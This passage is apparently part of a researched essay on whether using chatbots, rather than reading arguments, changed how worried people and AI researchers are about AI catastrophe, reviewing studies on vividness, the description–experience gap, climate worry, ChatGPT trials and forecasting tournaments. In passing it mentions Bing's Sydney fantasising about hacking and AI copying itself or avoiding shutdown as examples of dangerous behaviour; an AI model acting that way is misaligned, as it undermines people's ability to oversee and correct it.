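Even the smaller averages may be too high. Blondé and Girandola had to leave out studies that reported a non-significant result without giving the numbers. The results clustered on one side of the average, which can happen when researchers don't publish studies that found no effect. A test for this publication bias fell just short of significance. They concluded that the bias was unlikely, which seems too optimistic.

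These experiments measured attitudes and intentions, such as whether people liked a product or planned to stop smoking. They don't show how far a vivid message moves a probability estimate. They also mostly used short messages, whereas Bengio used ChatGPT for weeks. Still, an average effect this small gives little reason to expect that vividness alone would make a senior scientist abandon a view he had held for decades.

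People may also overestimate how persuasive vivid messages are. Blondé and Girandola cite two experiments by Collins and colleagues in which people judged vivid messages to be more persuasive than dull ones, though the vivid messages didn't change their attitudes any more. The readers of *Rabbit, Run* were similarly mistaken about the passages they thought had moved them.

### Fit, effort and emotion

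Smith and Shaffer suspected that vividness helps only when the image fits the message. They gave 45 students a text about smoking, drinking and weight. The dull version said that alcohol slows reactions and so makes accidents more likely. One vivid version warned of "bloody, bone-crushing accidents". The other said that alcohol slows reactions to a snail's pace, an image that is easy to picture but has nothing to do with danger. Readers of the first vivid version recalled about 6.5 of the arguments on average, while readers of each of the other two versions recalled about 4.2.

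A second experiment, with 288 students, used strong and weak arguments against telling the public about every terrorist threat to an airline. Smith and Shaffer reasoned that people who think about a message will be persuaded more by strong arguments than by weak ones. On a nine-point scale, the gap between strong and weak arguments was 2.6 points when the images fitted the message, 2.1 in the dull version, and 1.2 when the images didn't fit. Fitting images therefore seem to have helped some people notice which arguments were bad, rather than simply making them more gullible.

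Blondé and Girandola compared effects on attitudes across 31 experiments and found no sign that vividness worked better when it fitted the message, so the claim that it helps *only* then is too strong. If fit does matter, a chatbot's charming sonnet should do little to make an argument about losing control of machines more persuasive. Roose's conversation with Sydney should do more, because the image of a chatbot fantasising about hacking is close to the danger in question.

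In Smith and Shaffer's second experiment, images mattered mainly to students who don't much enjoy thinking hard. Students who do enjoy it distinguished good arguments from bad ones regardless of style. AI researchers presumably enjoy thinking hard, at least when they are reading about AI, so vividness should have affected them less than it affects most people. It is therefore a less promising explanation for changes in Bengio's and Hinton's beliefs than for changes in a casual user's.

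In *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, Kisielius and Sternthal (1986) proposed a different account, the availability-valence hypothesis. It holds that vividness brings more information to mind, and that its effect on persuasion depends on whether that information is favourable or unfavourable to the conclusion. This would explain why vividness sometimes helps, sometimes hurts and often does nothing. It also means that a memorable chat could make someone less worried about AI, if they remember the AI being patient and helpful.

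Some of Blondé and Girandola's results fit this account. Vividness had larger effects in experiments where people remembered more of the message, and it changed attitudes more when people had more positive thoughts about the message or when the topic itself was positive. The first two findings come from at most eight experiments each. Human extinction is an extremely negative topic, so the meta-analysis gives no particular reason to expect vividness to have a large effect on attitudes about it.

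By contrast, *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found that anecdotes can persuade more than statistics. It combined 61 papers that compared the two. Anecdotes were more persuasive when people were emotionally engaged, for example because the threat was severe, concerned their health or affected them personally, but less persuasive when engagement was low. An AI catastrophe is a severe threat that would affect everyone, so a story about a chatbot might well be more persuasive than a survey in which researchers give a median probability of 5%.

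But the written case for worrying about AI, in books such as Bostrom's, relies mainly on argument rather than statistics, because there are no records of past AI catastrophes to count. Freling and colleagues' finding doesn't show how a story compares with an abstract argument. Using a chatbot also differs somewhat from hearing an anecdote, because the user sees the outcomes first-hand. People respond differently to odds they have sampled themselves than to odds they have read, which psychologists call the description–experience gap.

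### What a good conversation makes easier to imagine

If a conversation makes something easier to imagine, it matters a good deal what that is. When GPT-4 writes working code or explains a joke, the user sees an example of a capable machine, but not of a machine escaping human control, let alone killing people. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that an accident temporarily seems more likely to a driver who sees an overturned car, but that driver has seen an actual accident.

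Capable AI is only one of the conditions for a catastrophe, so learning that a system is capable should raise someone's estimate of the risk by a limited amount. If a chat had convinced Carlsmith that the systems in his early report were certain to arrive by 2070, and had changed none of his other views, his estimate should have risen only from 5% to about 8%. To reach 50%, he would also have had to change his mind about what the systems would do, and a pleasant conversation contains little evidence about that.

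People don't always reason in separate steps, however. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event seems unique, people try to construct a story that leads to it from the present. They judge the event probable if a compelling story comes to mind and very unlikely if they can't think of a reasonable one. A reader of *Superintelligence* in 2014 had to imagine both the clever machine and everything it might do. After using GPT-4, the same reader already has a picture of the machine, so the whole story may feel more probable. Tversky and Kahneman offered this part of their theory as speculation. All ten of their experiments used questions with a correct answer, but researchers have no correct answer against which to check estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe.

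A conversation with ChatGPT can also make good outcomes easier to imagine, such as AI curing a disease after it has clearly explained a difficult diagnosis. Tversky and Kahneman also thought that people who have settled on one story find it harder to think of stories that end differently. If so, what people had read or heard before they opened ChatGPT could determine whether it frightened them. A vivid conversation would then strengthen an existing expectation instead of creating one, and two people could have the same conversation and change their beliefs in opposite directions.

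### Disasters that nobody can remember

Availability looks like a reason to distrust the alarm of 2023, but some writers on catastrophic risk argue that it is a better reason to distrust the calm that came before. If people judge probability by recalling examples, they will underestimate the probability of any disaster that has never happened. Yudkowsky (2008) made this argument in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*.

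Yudkowsky's evidence comes largely from floods. People refuse to buy flood insurance even when governments subsidise it so heavily that it costs far less than the expected losses. He quotes the geographer Robert Kates, who wrote in 1962 that people on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience". The worst flood they had seen recently seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they worried about. Yudkowsky also cites a study by Combs and Slovic, who counted reports of deaths in two newspapers. People's errors in estimating the likelihood of different causes of death correlated at 0.85 and 0.89 with the newspapers' selective coverage, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

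On this view, a vivid encounter with GPT-4 could correct an error. Someone who had put the probability of catastrophe near zero only because they couldn't picture a capable machine would have a better estimate after seeing one, though a careful reading of the argument should already have corrected their estimate.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that people who had relied on memory were likely to have estimated the risk too low. It doesn't show how far they should raise their estimate, and someone who goes from 1% to 60% may have replaced one error with a larger one. Insurers can use records of many rivers over many years to calculate a fair price for flood insurance, and so show that homeowners are too complacent. Nobody has comparable records for AI, so showing that a catastrophe estimate was too low requires a reason for a higher figure that doesn't depend on how easy the catastrophe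 is to imagine.

It is also doubtful that people lacked images of an AI catastrophe, even though none had happened. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that a film about an accidental nuclear war can make such a war seem more likely. Films about murderous machines are far older than ChatGPT, and President Biden had watched one. These images may have made the danger seem more probable to some people and more like fiction to others.

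Yudkowsky's argument can also imply that chatbots will reassure people about AI. He notes that dams and levees prevent small floods, which tends to make residents feel safe and take fewer precautions against large ones. Most people who use a chatbot every day see only minor failures, such as an invented quotation or a wrong date. If people worry only about problems as bad as those they have recently experienced, these users may conclude that AI failures don't get much worse.

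## Learning from experience and learning from description

Experiments with gambles give another reason to expect that everyday use of a chatbot would calm people. People who learn about a gamble by trying it repeatedly tend to give its rare outcomes too little weight, while people who read the odds tend to give them too much. This description–experience gap counts against the psychological claim, which depends on direct experience making a danger seem larger than reading about it does.

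### Six gambles, read or sampled

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, recruited 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half of them read descriptions of gambles on a screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, each of which stood for a gamble they knew nothing about. Each press showed one random outcome from that button's gamble, at no cost. These students could press either button as often as they liked, in any order, until they felt ready to choose which gamble to play once for real money, at two cents a point.

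Each student faced three of six problems, so 25 students in each group answered each problem. The first was a choice between an 80% chance of 4 points and a certain 3 points. The gamble has the higher expected value, or average payoff over many plays, at 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points. Only 36% of the students who read the odds chose the gamble, compared with 88% of those who pressed the buttons.

| Option with the higher expected value | Other option | Chose the first option after reading | Chose the first option after sampling |
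|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

Sampling helped students find the higher expected value in two problems and hurt them in four. In all six, the rare outcome had less influence on students who sampled than on those who read descriptions. In the first problem, the rare outcome was winning nothing, which had a 20% probability. It put off many readers, but 24 of the 25 samplers had seen it in less than 20% of their draws.

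The third problem comes closest to a question about catastrophe, because the choice is between a small certain loss and a small chance of a large one. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, versus 72% of those who sampled. All 12 samplers who had seen the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13.

Hertwig and colleagues found two likely causes. One was that students stopped early, after a median of 15 presses across both buttons. On average across the problems, 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than expected. Suppose 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of some outcome, so they see it twice on average. About 285 will see it exactly twice, 323 more often, and 392 once or never. The average is still two because some of the 323 see it four or five times.

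The other cause was recency. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted only 59%. A rare outcome is unlikely to be among the last few draws, so even someone who has seen it can end up giving it less weight.

### How large the gap is, and whether bad luck explains it

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined 80 datasets from experiments of this kind. The average gap was much smaller than in the original study. It was 9.7 percentage points when they counted choices in which people gave the rare outcome too little weight, and 13.4 points when they counted departures from prospect theory, the standard psychological model of choice between options with stated odds.

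The average combines types of problem with very different gaps. When one option was safe and the other risky, the gap was about 20 points, and it grew as the rare outcome became rarer. When both options were risky, the gap was about 7.5 points, and on the first measure it nearly disappeared. One reason is that both gambles may then contain a rare outcome, and the effects of the two rare outcomes can cancel out.

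Researchers disagree about how much of the gap is psychological. In *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, Fox and Hadar (2006) reanalysed the original data using prospect theory, according to which people overweight small probabilities. The theory predicted only 27% of the samplers' choices from the true odds, but 69% from the frequencies each student had actually seen, slightly more than the 63% it predicted for readers. Fox and Hadar also had 46 other students estimate the probabilities after sampling, and the estimates closely matched what the students had seen. On this account, samplers and readers treat odds in the same way, but choose differently because they have seen different odds.

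Wulff and colleagues agree that this sampling error is the largest cause. When people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials. But a gap remained in trials where the frequency a person saw was within 10% of the true probability, so sampling error probably isn't the whole explanation. Hadar and Fox (2009), in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, attribute much of the gap to a slightly different cause, which is that people who sample may not know which outcomes are possible, while people who read the odds do.

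That last suggestion matters for chatbots, because many people who used one had also heard that AI might be dangerous. *The description–experience gap in risky choice* (Hertwig and Erev, 2009), a review of the research, reports that rare outcomes appeared to have more influence on people who had sampled the options when those people were also told which outcomes were possible. It also reports that a warning has more effect if it comes before someone has had safe and enjoyable experience of a risk. A person who read Bostrom in 2014 and first used a chatbot in 2022 should therefore have been easier to alarm than one who heard the warning after six months of getting a chatbot's help with emails.

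### A thousand uneventful conversations

Hertwig and colleagues introduce their experiment with a disagreement between doctors and parents over vaccination. Parents who look up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after it. Doctors know this figure too, but they have also seen many children vaccinated without harm. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has roughly a 93% chance of never having seen such a seizure.

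The same arithmetic applies to chatbots. Suppose a chatbot behaves alarmingly, as Sydney did with Roose, in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. The chance of having 1,000 conversations in a row without such behavior is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%. A user who has ten conversations a day would need nearly two years to have an even chance of seeing it at least once.

Most users would therefore see nothing wrong and might conclude, on weak evidence, that nothing was wrong. Even if the chatbot misbehaved thirty times as often, in 3 of every 1,000 conversations, about one user in twenty would still see no misbehavior in 1,000 conversations. The 10% who did see an alarming case would overestimate how often such cases happen, because even one in 1,000 conversations is at least ten times the true rate.

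So experience should frighten a small minority of people and reassure nearly everyone else. That fits Roose, who had one very strange evening. It doesn't fit Bengio or Hinton, who were struck by things the models did routinely and didn't describe a rare, frightening failure.

If a million users each had 1,000 conversations, about 95,000 of them would meet at least one alarming case. If a few of them publish what they saw, millions of others can read it. Those readers are learning from description, and a transcript doesn't show them how rare such cases are, because it leaves out all the dull conversations. If the laboratory results carry over, people who only read Roose's transcript could have ended up more worried about such behaviour than regular users of the same chatbot, which is the reverse of the psychological claim.

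### Weber's explanation of calm about climate change

The psychologist Elke Weber, one of the four researchers who ran the button experiment, used the distinction in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006) to explain why the public worried less about global warming than climate scientists did. She argued that worry is what makes people take precautions, and that they come to feel at risk either by suffering the bad consequences themselves, usually more than once, or, less effectively, by thinking about an expert's statistical summary.

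In 2006 few people in rich countries had suffered serious harm that they could connect with climate change. Even farmers and fishermen, who depend on the weather, might not have noticed enough to be alarmed. Most people knew of the danger only from descriptions that presented it as distant, gradual and abstract. Climate scientists had better information and more training in trusting analysis, and some had seen the changes firsthand in the Arctic or on Pacific islands.

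AI seems to be a parallel case, because ChatGPT let people experience AI instead of reading about it. Carlsmith's complaint that the danger "didn't feel real" resembles Weber's account of the public's attitude to global warming.

But Weber's argument doesn't follow directly from the experiment. In the laboratory, people who read about a small risk give it too much weight, whereas Weber describes a public that reads about a large risk and hardly worries. Weber acknowledges that people sometimes ignore small risks they have read about, and suggests that how much dread a risk arouses may determine whether they exaggerate or dismiss it. That is a reasonable guess, but it explains people's reactions by their feelings, and the gambles in the experiment involved very little feeling.

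Experience also has opposite effects in her two main examples. Doctors have more experience of vaccination than parents do and worry less, while climate scientists have more experience of warming than the public and worry more. The two cases are consistent because the effect of experience depends on what a person has seen, and the doctors have mostly seen healthy children while the scientists have seen melting ice. To predict whether using a chatbot will raise or lower someone's worry, one has to know what the chatbot did.

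### Later evidence on weather and worry

Dablander (2025), in *Climate hazard experience linked to increased climate risk perception worldwide*, used survey answers from 128,093 people in 142 countries to test whether first-hand experience raises concern about climate change. People who had lived through a climate-related hazard were more likely to call climate change a very serious threat than people in the same country who had not. This held for all eleven types of hazard. The difference associated with a heatwave was about as large as the one associated with a university education. In the University of Amsterdam's *Extreme weather shapes climate change perceptions worldwide* (2025), Dablander calls such experiences a psychological "gateway" that makes a distant idea personal.

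A survey of this kind can't easily show whether the experience or the concern came first. In the Niskanen Center interview *Don't expect extreme weather to spur climate policy change*, the geographer Peter Howe points out that people who already worry about climate change may be more likely to say that it has affected them. Studies that use weather records instead of people's own reports avoid this problem, and Howe describes their results as mixed.

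In *Come Rain or Shine*, Sansone (2026) combined a long-running survey of British households with temperature records. Interview dates were largely random, so he could compare people interviewed at different times around a spell of extreme heat. The heat raised concern about the climate by about 3% of its average level, and the effect faded within two to three months. Repeated exposure over several years lowered concern.

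Weber has also become more cautious. In *Seeing Is Believing* (2020), she still considers personal experience far more convincing than "pallid statistics", but adds that "believing is seeing", because people notice what confirms the views of their group. She also reports a test of her earlier idea, in which people rated climate change far below the average hazard for dread but gave high ratings to the storms and other disasters it worsens.

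If chatbots affect worry the way heatwaves do, they should cause a small rise that mostly disappears by the next season. That would help explain why surveys of AI researchers found no lasting jump in the typical estimate. It doesn't explain why Bengio and Hinton were still giving warnings long after their first surprise.

The climate research suggests another explanation for the timing of the alarm. Weber describes an experiment in which Argentine farmers rated their worries before and after receiving a forecast of bad weather. Their worry about the weather rose and their worry about politics fell, although the political situation hadn't changed. She concludes that people may have a "finite pool of worry". If so, some people might have become more worried about AI in 2023 because the Covid-19 pandemic was receding. This is only speculation, but such a shift would raise concern about AI even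 if the chatbots had no effect.

### What a conversation samples

Flood victims experience an example of the harm that climate scientists predict, but people who chat with GPT-4 see only a capable machine. Their experience is more like visiting a new coal-fired power station and seeing a possible cause of future harm working extremely well.

The laboratory gap between learning from experience and learning from description applies only partly to chatting with GPT-4. Each button in the experiment stood for a fixed gamble, and every press revealed one of its payoffs, so a student who kept pressing would eventually see the large loss. A user can't learn the probability of human extinction this way, because extinction would happen only once and no number of conversations with GPT-4 would let the user observe it. The conversations are a sample of how one model behaves when people chat with it,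 so they don't show what later systems would do if companies gave them more freedom to act.

This limits the reassurance as well as the alarm. The arithmetic of rare events applies to misbehaviour by current chatbots, and 1,000 uneventful conversations are weak evidence that such misbehaviour is uncommon. They provide almost no evidence about a more capable successor. People may feel reassured about the successor anyway, as the doctors do about the vaccine, but the doctors have experience with the vaccine they are judging.

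The experiments also differ from chatting with GPT-4 in smaller ways. They measured which gamble people chose, and when Fox and Hadar asked for probabilities the answers were quite accurate, so the gap is weak evidence about how anyone estimates the chance of catastrophe. Users decide what to ask and can steer a chatbot towards a bad outcome, as Roose did with Sydney, whereas the students couldn't steer the buttons. The gap is also large mainly when one option is safe, and decisions about AI may not offer a safe option, since giving up the technology has its own drawbacks and uncertainties.

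Talking to a chatbot is a good way to learn about things that happen often, and its abilities show in nearly every reply. Suppose someone believes that a chatbot can answer only one in ten hard questions in their field. They ask ten, and it answers eight correctly. If their belief were right, the chance of a result that good would be less than one in a million. Ten questions are therefore enough to overturn a mistaken view of what the model can do. But a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations would probably not show up in 1,000.

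Not everyone will ask the ten questions. Hertwig and Erev describe the "hot-stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on any stove again, even a cold one. People stop sampling after one bad experience, so they never find out that they were unlucky or that things have changed. Bengio also began by collecting failures but kept going, whereas someone who tried ChatGPT in December 2022, caught it inventing a reference and gave up would have missed the improvement in GPT-4.

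First-hand experience usually makes people give less weight to rare dangers, not more. Using a chatbot can still quickly correct a low opinion of what machines can do, and it can make that ability feel real in a way that a table of test scores may not. But the reason to think that capable machines are dangerous will usually have to come from reading, as it did for Bengio, or from other people.

If this narrower claim is right, a striking conversation should raise the estimates of people who know the argument for danger but thought the technology was far off. It should have much less effect on people who have never heard the argument, and little effect on those who, like Carlsmith, already expected the capability.

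## Experiments and surveys on whether chatbots or arguments change worry about AI

In experiments so far, ordinary people who used a chatbot became less worried about AI or didn't change their general views, while short written warnings made people slightly more worried. These results are nearly the opposite of the psychological claim. But the trials mostly gave members of the public a harmless task, whereas the claim is about researchers, journalists and officials, many of whom explored a chatbot freely.

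### Work tasks with ChatGPT

The largest trial is reported in *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024). In July 2023, the researchers recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the UK and gave them the same three tasks. Participants improved a harsh email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing texts on universal basic income were, and answered questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged 504 randomly chosen participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Everyone then answered questions about AI.

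| Statement | Agreed, group without ChatGPT | Difference in the ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 49% | −10 points |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 67% | −8 points |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 62% | +9 points |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 49% | +8 points |
| A machine or program is likely to replace me at work | 19% | −3 points (possibly chance) |
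| I am likely to lose my job for lack of technological skill | 9% | No difference |

Before the trial, the researchers registered the opposite hypothesis, that using ChatGPT would make people more negative about AI. The 10-point fall in the first row has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the true effect might be quite small, but it is very unlikely to be a rise.

Everyone in the sample already had a ChatGPT account, which Haslberger and colleagues acknowledge may have muted any "wow" effect. Still, only 30% used ChatGPT at least once a week and 23% said they never used it, and the results were similar when the researchers left out the frequent users. The survey company drew the sample from 5,350 account holders, of whom only 865 were paying for ChatGPT, so most participants probably used GPT-3.5.

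The question about humanity also measures the worry under debate only loosely. Participants were asked whether they agreed, not how probable they thought the threat was, and a "serious threat" could mean mass unemployment or fake news as easily as extinction. The setting also favored the chatbot, since people who have just had help with a tedious task, with a bonus for the best performers, have reason to think well of the helper.

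The average also doesn't show how many people moved in each direction. If 3% of the ChatGPT users had become alarmed and 13% had been reassured, the result would be the same 10-point fall. The trial therefore can't rule out that ChatGPT frightened a few people badly, but it is evidence against the idea that using ChatGPT generally frightens people.

The published version, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2025), *Rage against the machine?*, focuses on social policy. People who used ChatGPT were no more afraid for their own jobs, but they were more supportive of government help with retraining. The researchers suggest that users expected to gain from AI while recognising that others might lose. They caution in the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) that the answers reflect mid-2023, when few workplaces had adopted such tools, and that fear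 for one's own job may grow as more do.

### First chats and longer ones

An earlier trial dealt better with the problem of prior experience. Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025), in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, studied 220 people in April 2023, when many adults had little or no experience of chatbots. Some had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, and the rest did not. Those who chatted were less afraid of the chatbot and of AI in medicine. They also enjoyed the chatbot more but were more critical of what it could do. Their views on more abstract or speculative uses of AI and their hopes for what AI might do for society hardly changed.

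This trial comes closest to testing the first impression, and it detected no rise in alarm, but its sample was small. If the two groups were about equal in size, it could reliably detect only effects larger than about 0.4 standard deviations, so it could have missed a modest rise in worry about speculative dangers.

The effect of using a chatbot on people's views of AI seems to depend on what they do with it. In *Use matters* (Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski, 2025), people used ChatGPT in a laboratory for three 20-minute sessions. This made them more accepting of AI, and the effect was larger when they explored ChatGPT with some guidance than when they used it to get something done. Exploration also encouraged solutionism (the belief that technology can solve all major problems), including some uncritical beliefs about what AI will be able to do in future.

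Guided exploration resembles what Bengio and Roose did more than editing an email does. But a stronger belief in AI's future capabilities seems to have made these participants hopeful, whereas it made Bengio afraid.

In a longer study from Singapore, *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026), 52 people recruited at a university spent five days talking to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, as a friend for at least five minutes each evening, and another five days writing a journal, in random order. They rated the technology as more empathetic and more lifelike after chatting than after journaling, but their general attitudes to AI were no different. The study had no baseline measurements, though, and 52 people is too few to rule out small changes in attitude.

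Testing the psychological claim requires comparing chatting with reading or watching a description. Manschein's (2023) master's thesis, *AI and the Future of Politics*, comes close to this design. In it, 199 people chatted freely with a program based on GPT-3.5, 226 watched an informational video about the technology, and 327 did neither. But Manschein studied populism and income redistribution, not AI risk; an added question about catastrophe would have made this the most useful experiment on the subject. The people who chatted or watched were roughly 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to agree that the general will of the people should prevail, and no more or less likely to support redistribution.

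### Panels and surveys of users

Trials measure what happens within minutes or days. Surveys cover longer periods, but people choose whether to use a chatbot, so it is hard to tell what effect using it had on them.

In spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed, researchers asked a panel of 5,899 people in Denmark whether the benefits of AI in healthcare outweighed the risks. They asked them again in 2024, by which time 1,195 had tried ChatGPT. Among those who had been unsure in 2022, 29% of ChatGPT users now thought the benefits were greater, compared with 14% of non-users. People who had a definite opinion in 2022 were less likely to become unsure if they had used ChatGPT, but the researchers found no evidence that using it made their views more positive or more negative.

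The panel as a whole became gloomier about AI. The share who thought the risks outweighed the benefits doubled, from 3.3% to 6.7%, and the share who thought the reverse fell from 40% to 35%. The trend was weaker among ChatGPT users, so personal use is unlikely to have caused it. News coverage is an obvious alternative explanation.

In 2022, 62% of the people who later tried ChatGPT already saw net benefits in AI, compared with 35% of the rest. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and diabetes (about half the panel had diabetes, and most were in their sixties), but they couldn't adjust for everything that makes a person curious about a new program. In one version of the analysis, which didn't weight the sample to match the wider population, unsure people who used ChatGPT were more likely to move to either definite answer, including that the risks were greater. That fits the idea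 that a conversation makes people more decided without pushing them toward a particular view. These opinions were about AI in hospitals, which is a very different question from whether AI could cause human extinction.

Newer surveys have mixed results on whether familiarity with technology goes with less worry about AI. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, describes an online study in which people more familiar with technology had more favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. Barisione, Rama and Marolla (2025), in *Between AI fear and digital agency*, examined fears about AI's power over what people know, and suggest that less experienced users may overestimate the risks. But in a bulletin comparing heavy and light users' fears about employment, the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, concludes that "Familiarity does not breed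 comfort". A survey of company managers likewise found that firms with extensive experience of AI were more likely to express concern about it and to oppose regulating it.

These results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish the risks people have in mind. People who use AI heavily at work see every day how much of their job it can do, which is a good reason to worry about the job but much weaker evidence that AI will end humanity. None of these surveys shows that using AI caused people's opinions, since those who already liked AI may have used it more.

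### Headlines and short readings

Part of the psychological claim is that text moved people less than conversation did. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested how far text moves the public in three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines with opening passages about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups would read similar prose.

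The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster. On a five-point scale, the rise was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also found a rise of 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but this was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Even people who read the catastrophe headlines rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

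The effect is small, but a few minutes of reading headlines seems to have shifted opinion about as much as half an hour of using ChatGPT did in the British trial, in the opposite direction. Agreement in that trial fell from 49% to 39%, which corresponds to a shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation in the underlying attitude. If answers on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.2, the headlines shifted opinion by a little over a fifth of a standard deviation. This comparison is rough because the questions were different and were asked in different years.

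The comparison isn't quite a fair test of the claim. Participants in the headline experiments read that AI was dangerous, while those who did the ChatGPT tasks did not, so the two groups differed in what information they received as well as how they received it. The headline experiments also measured opinion right after participants had read five warnings in a row, when they may have guessed what the researchers were interested in. Many would probably have returned to their earlier opinions by the following week.

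AI experts' views are harder to change, or at least to change quickly. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field randomly gave experts one of four short readings. These were an account of the problem by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid, emotional scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an ordinary magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading.

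Readers became very slightly more concerned on average, but the change was small enough to be due to chance, and Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario did no better than the other readings. They found Russell's piece the most convincing. One complained that the reading had no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". The experiment is weak support for the idea that text fails to move experts, because only 87 people got past the reading. With about 22 in each group, it would probably have missed any difference between two readings smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations, which would be a huge effect for five minutes' reading. It is better evidence about vividness, because Aschenbrenner's scenario clearly didn't have a dramatic effect.

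### Forecasters who argued for months

Longer exposure to argument has also changed few minds. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ended a month before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants were either experts in fields such as AI and pandemics or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They explained their forecasts to each other in writing, and the organisers offered money for persuading others.

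The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

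Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for replies, forgetting the subject, and never developing any connection with a team of mostly anonymous usernames. Another said they had often learned things from live conversation but doubted they had ever learned anything from a comment thread. If they are right, the tournament is partly evidence that comment threads are a bad way to argue. It also lends some support to conversation, though with people rather than chatbots.

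In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The median sceptic's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%.

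The project began a few weeks after GPT-4's release, so it would have missed a sudden jump in March. But it shows why an impressive conversation might leave a sceptic unmoved. Both groups already thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would become far more capable than people, how often such systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

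The sceptics said their views would shift if they saw a real demonstration of dangerous behaviour, such as an AI copying itself or avoiding being shut down. Progress in many ordinary capabilities mattered much less to either side, and GPT-4 writing good code would have counted as ordinary progress.

Six concerned participants became less pessimistic during the project, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. Three people is a small sample, but their answers are a reason not to assume that everyone influenced by GPT-4 became more afraid.

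Forecasting AI progress accurately doesn't seem to go with fear of it either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checked the predictions from 2022 that had come due. Participants had badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, of AI systems reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as they did, in July 2025. But across all the questions that had come due, which also covered climate technology and weapons, people's accuracy was unrelated to their estimates of existential risk. Surprise at a capability can lead someone to worry, as Bengio and Hinton reported, but not reliably.

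### Interviews with AI researchers before ChatGPT

One interview study suggests that arguments can have a lasting effect on experts. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to one of two leading machine-learning conferences. In each interview, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes, Gates presented some of the arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. Shermohammed, who analysed the interviews, reports that five to six months later, 51% said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

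These researchers weren't reacting to ChatGPT, which didn't exist at either point. If an hour of argument could affect about half of an ordinary group of AI researchers for months, the arguments were more persuasive before ChatGPT than the psychological claim suggests. Perhaps few researchers had ever listened to them carefully.

The figure should be discounted somewhat. The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many people would have reported a change without an interview. "A lasting effect" could mean a much higher estimate of the danger or only a new interest in the subject. People are also poor judges of what has influenced them, as the shoppers who chose among identical stockings showed.

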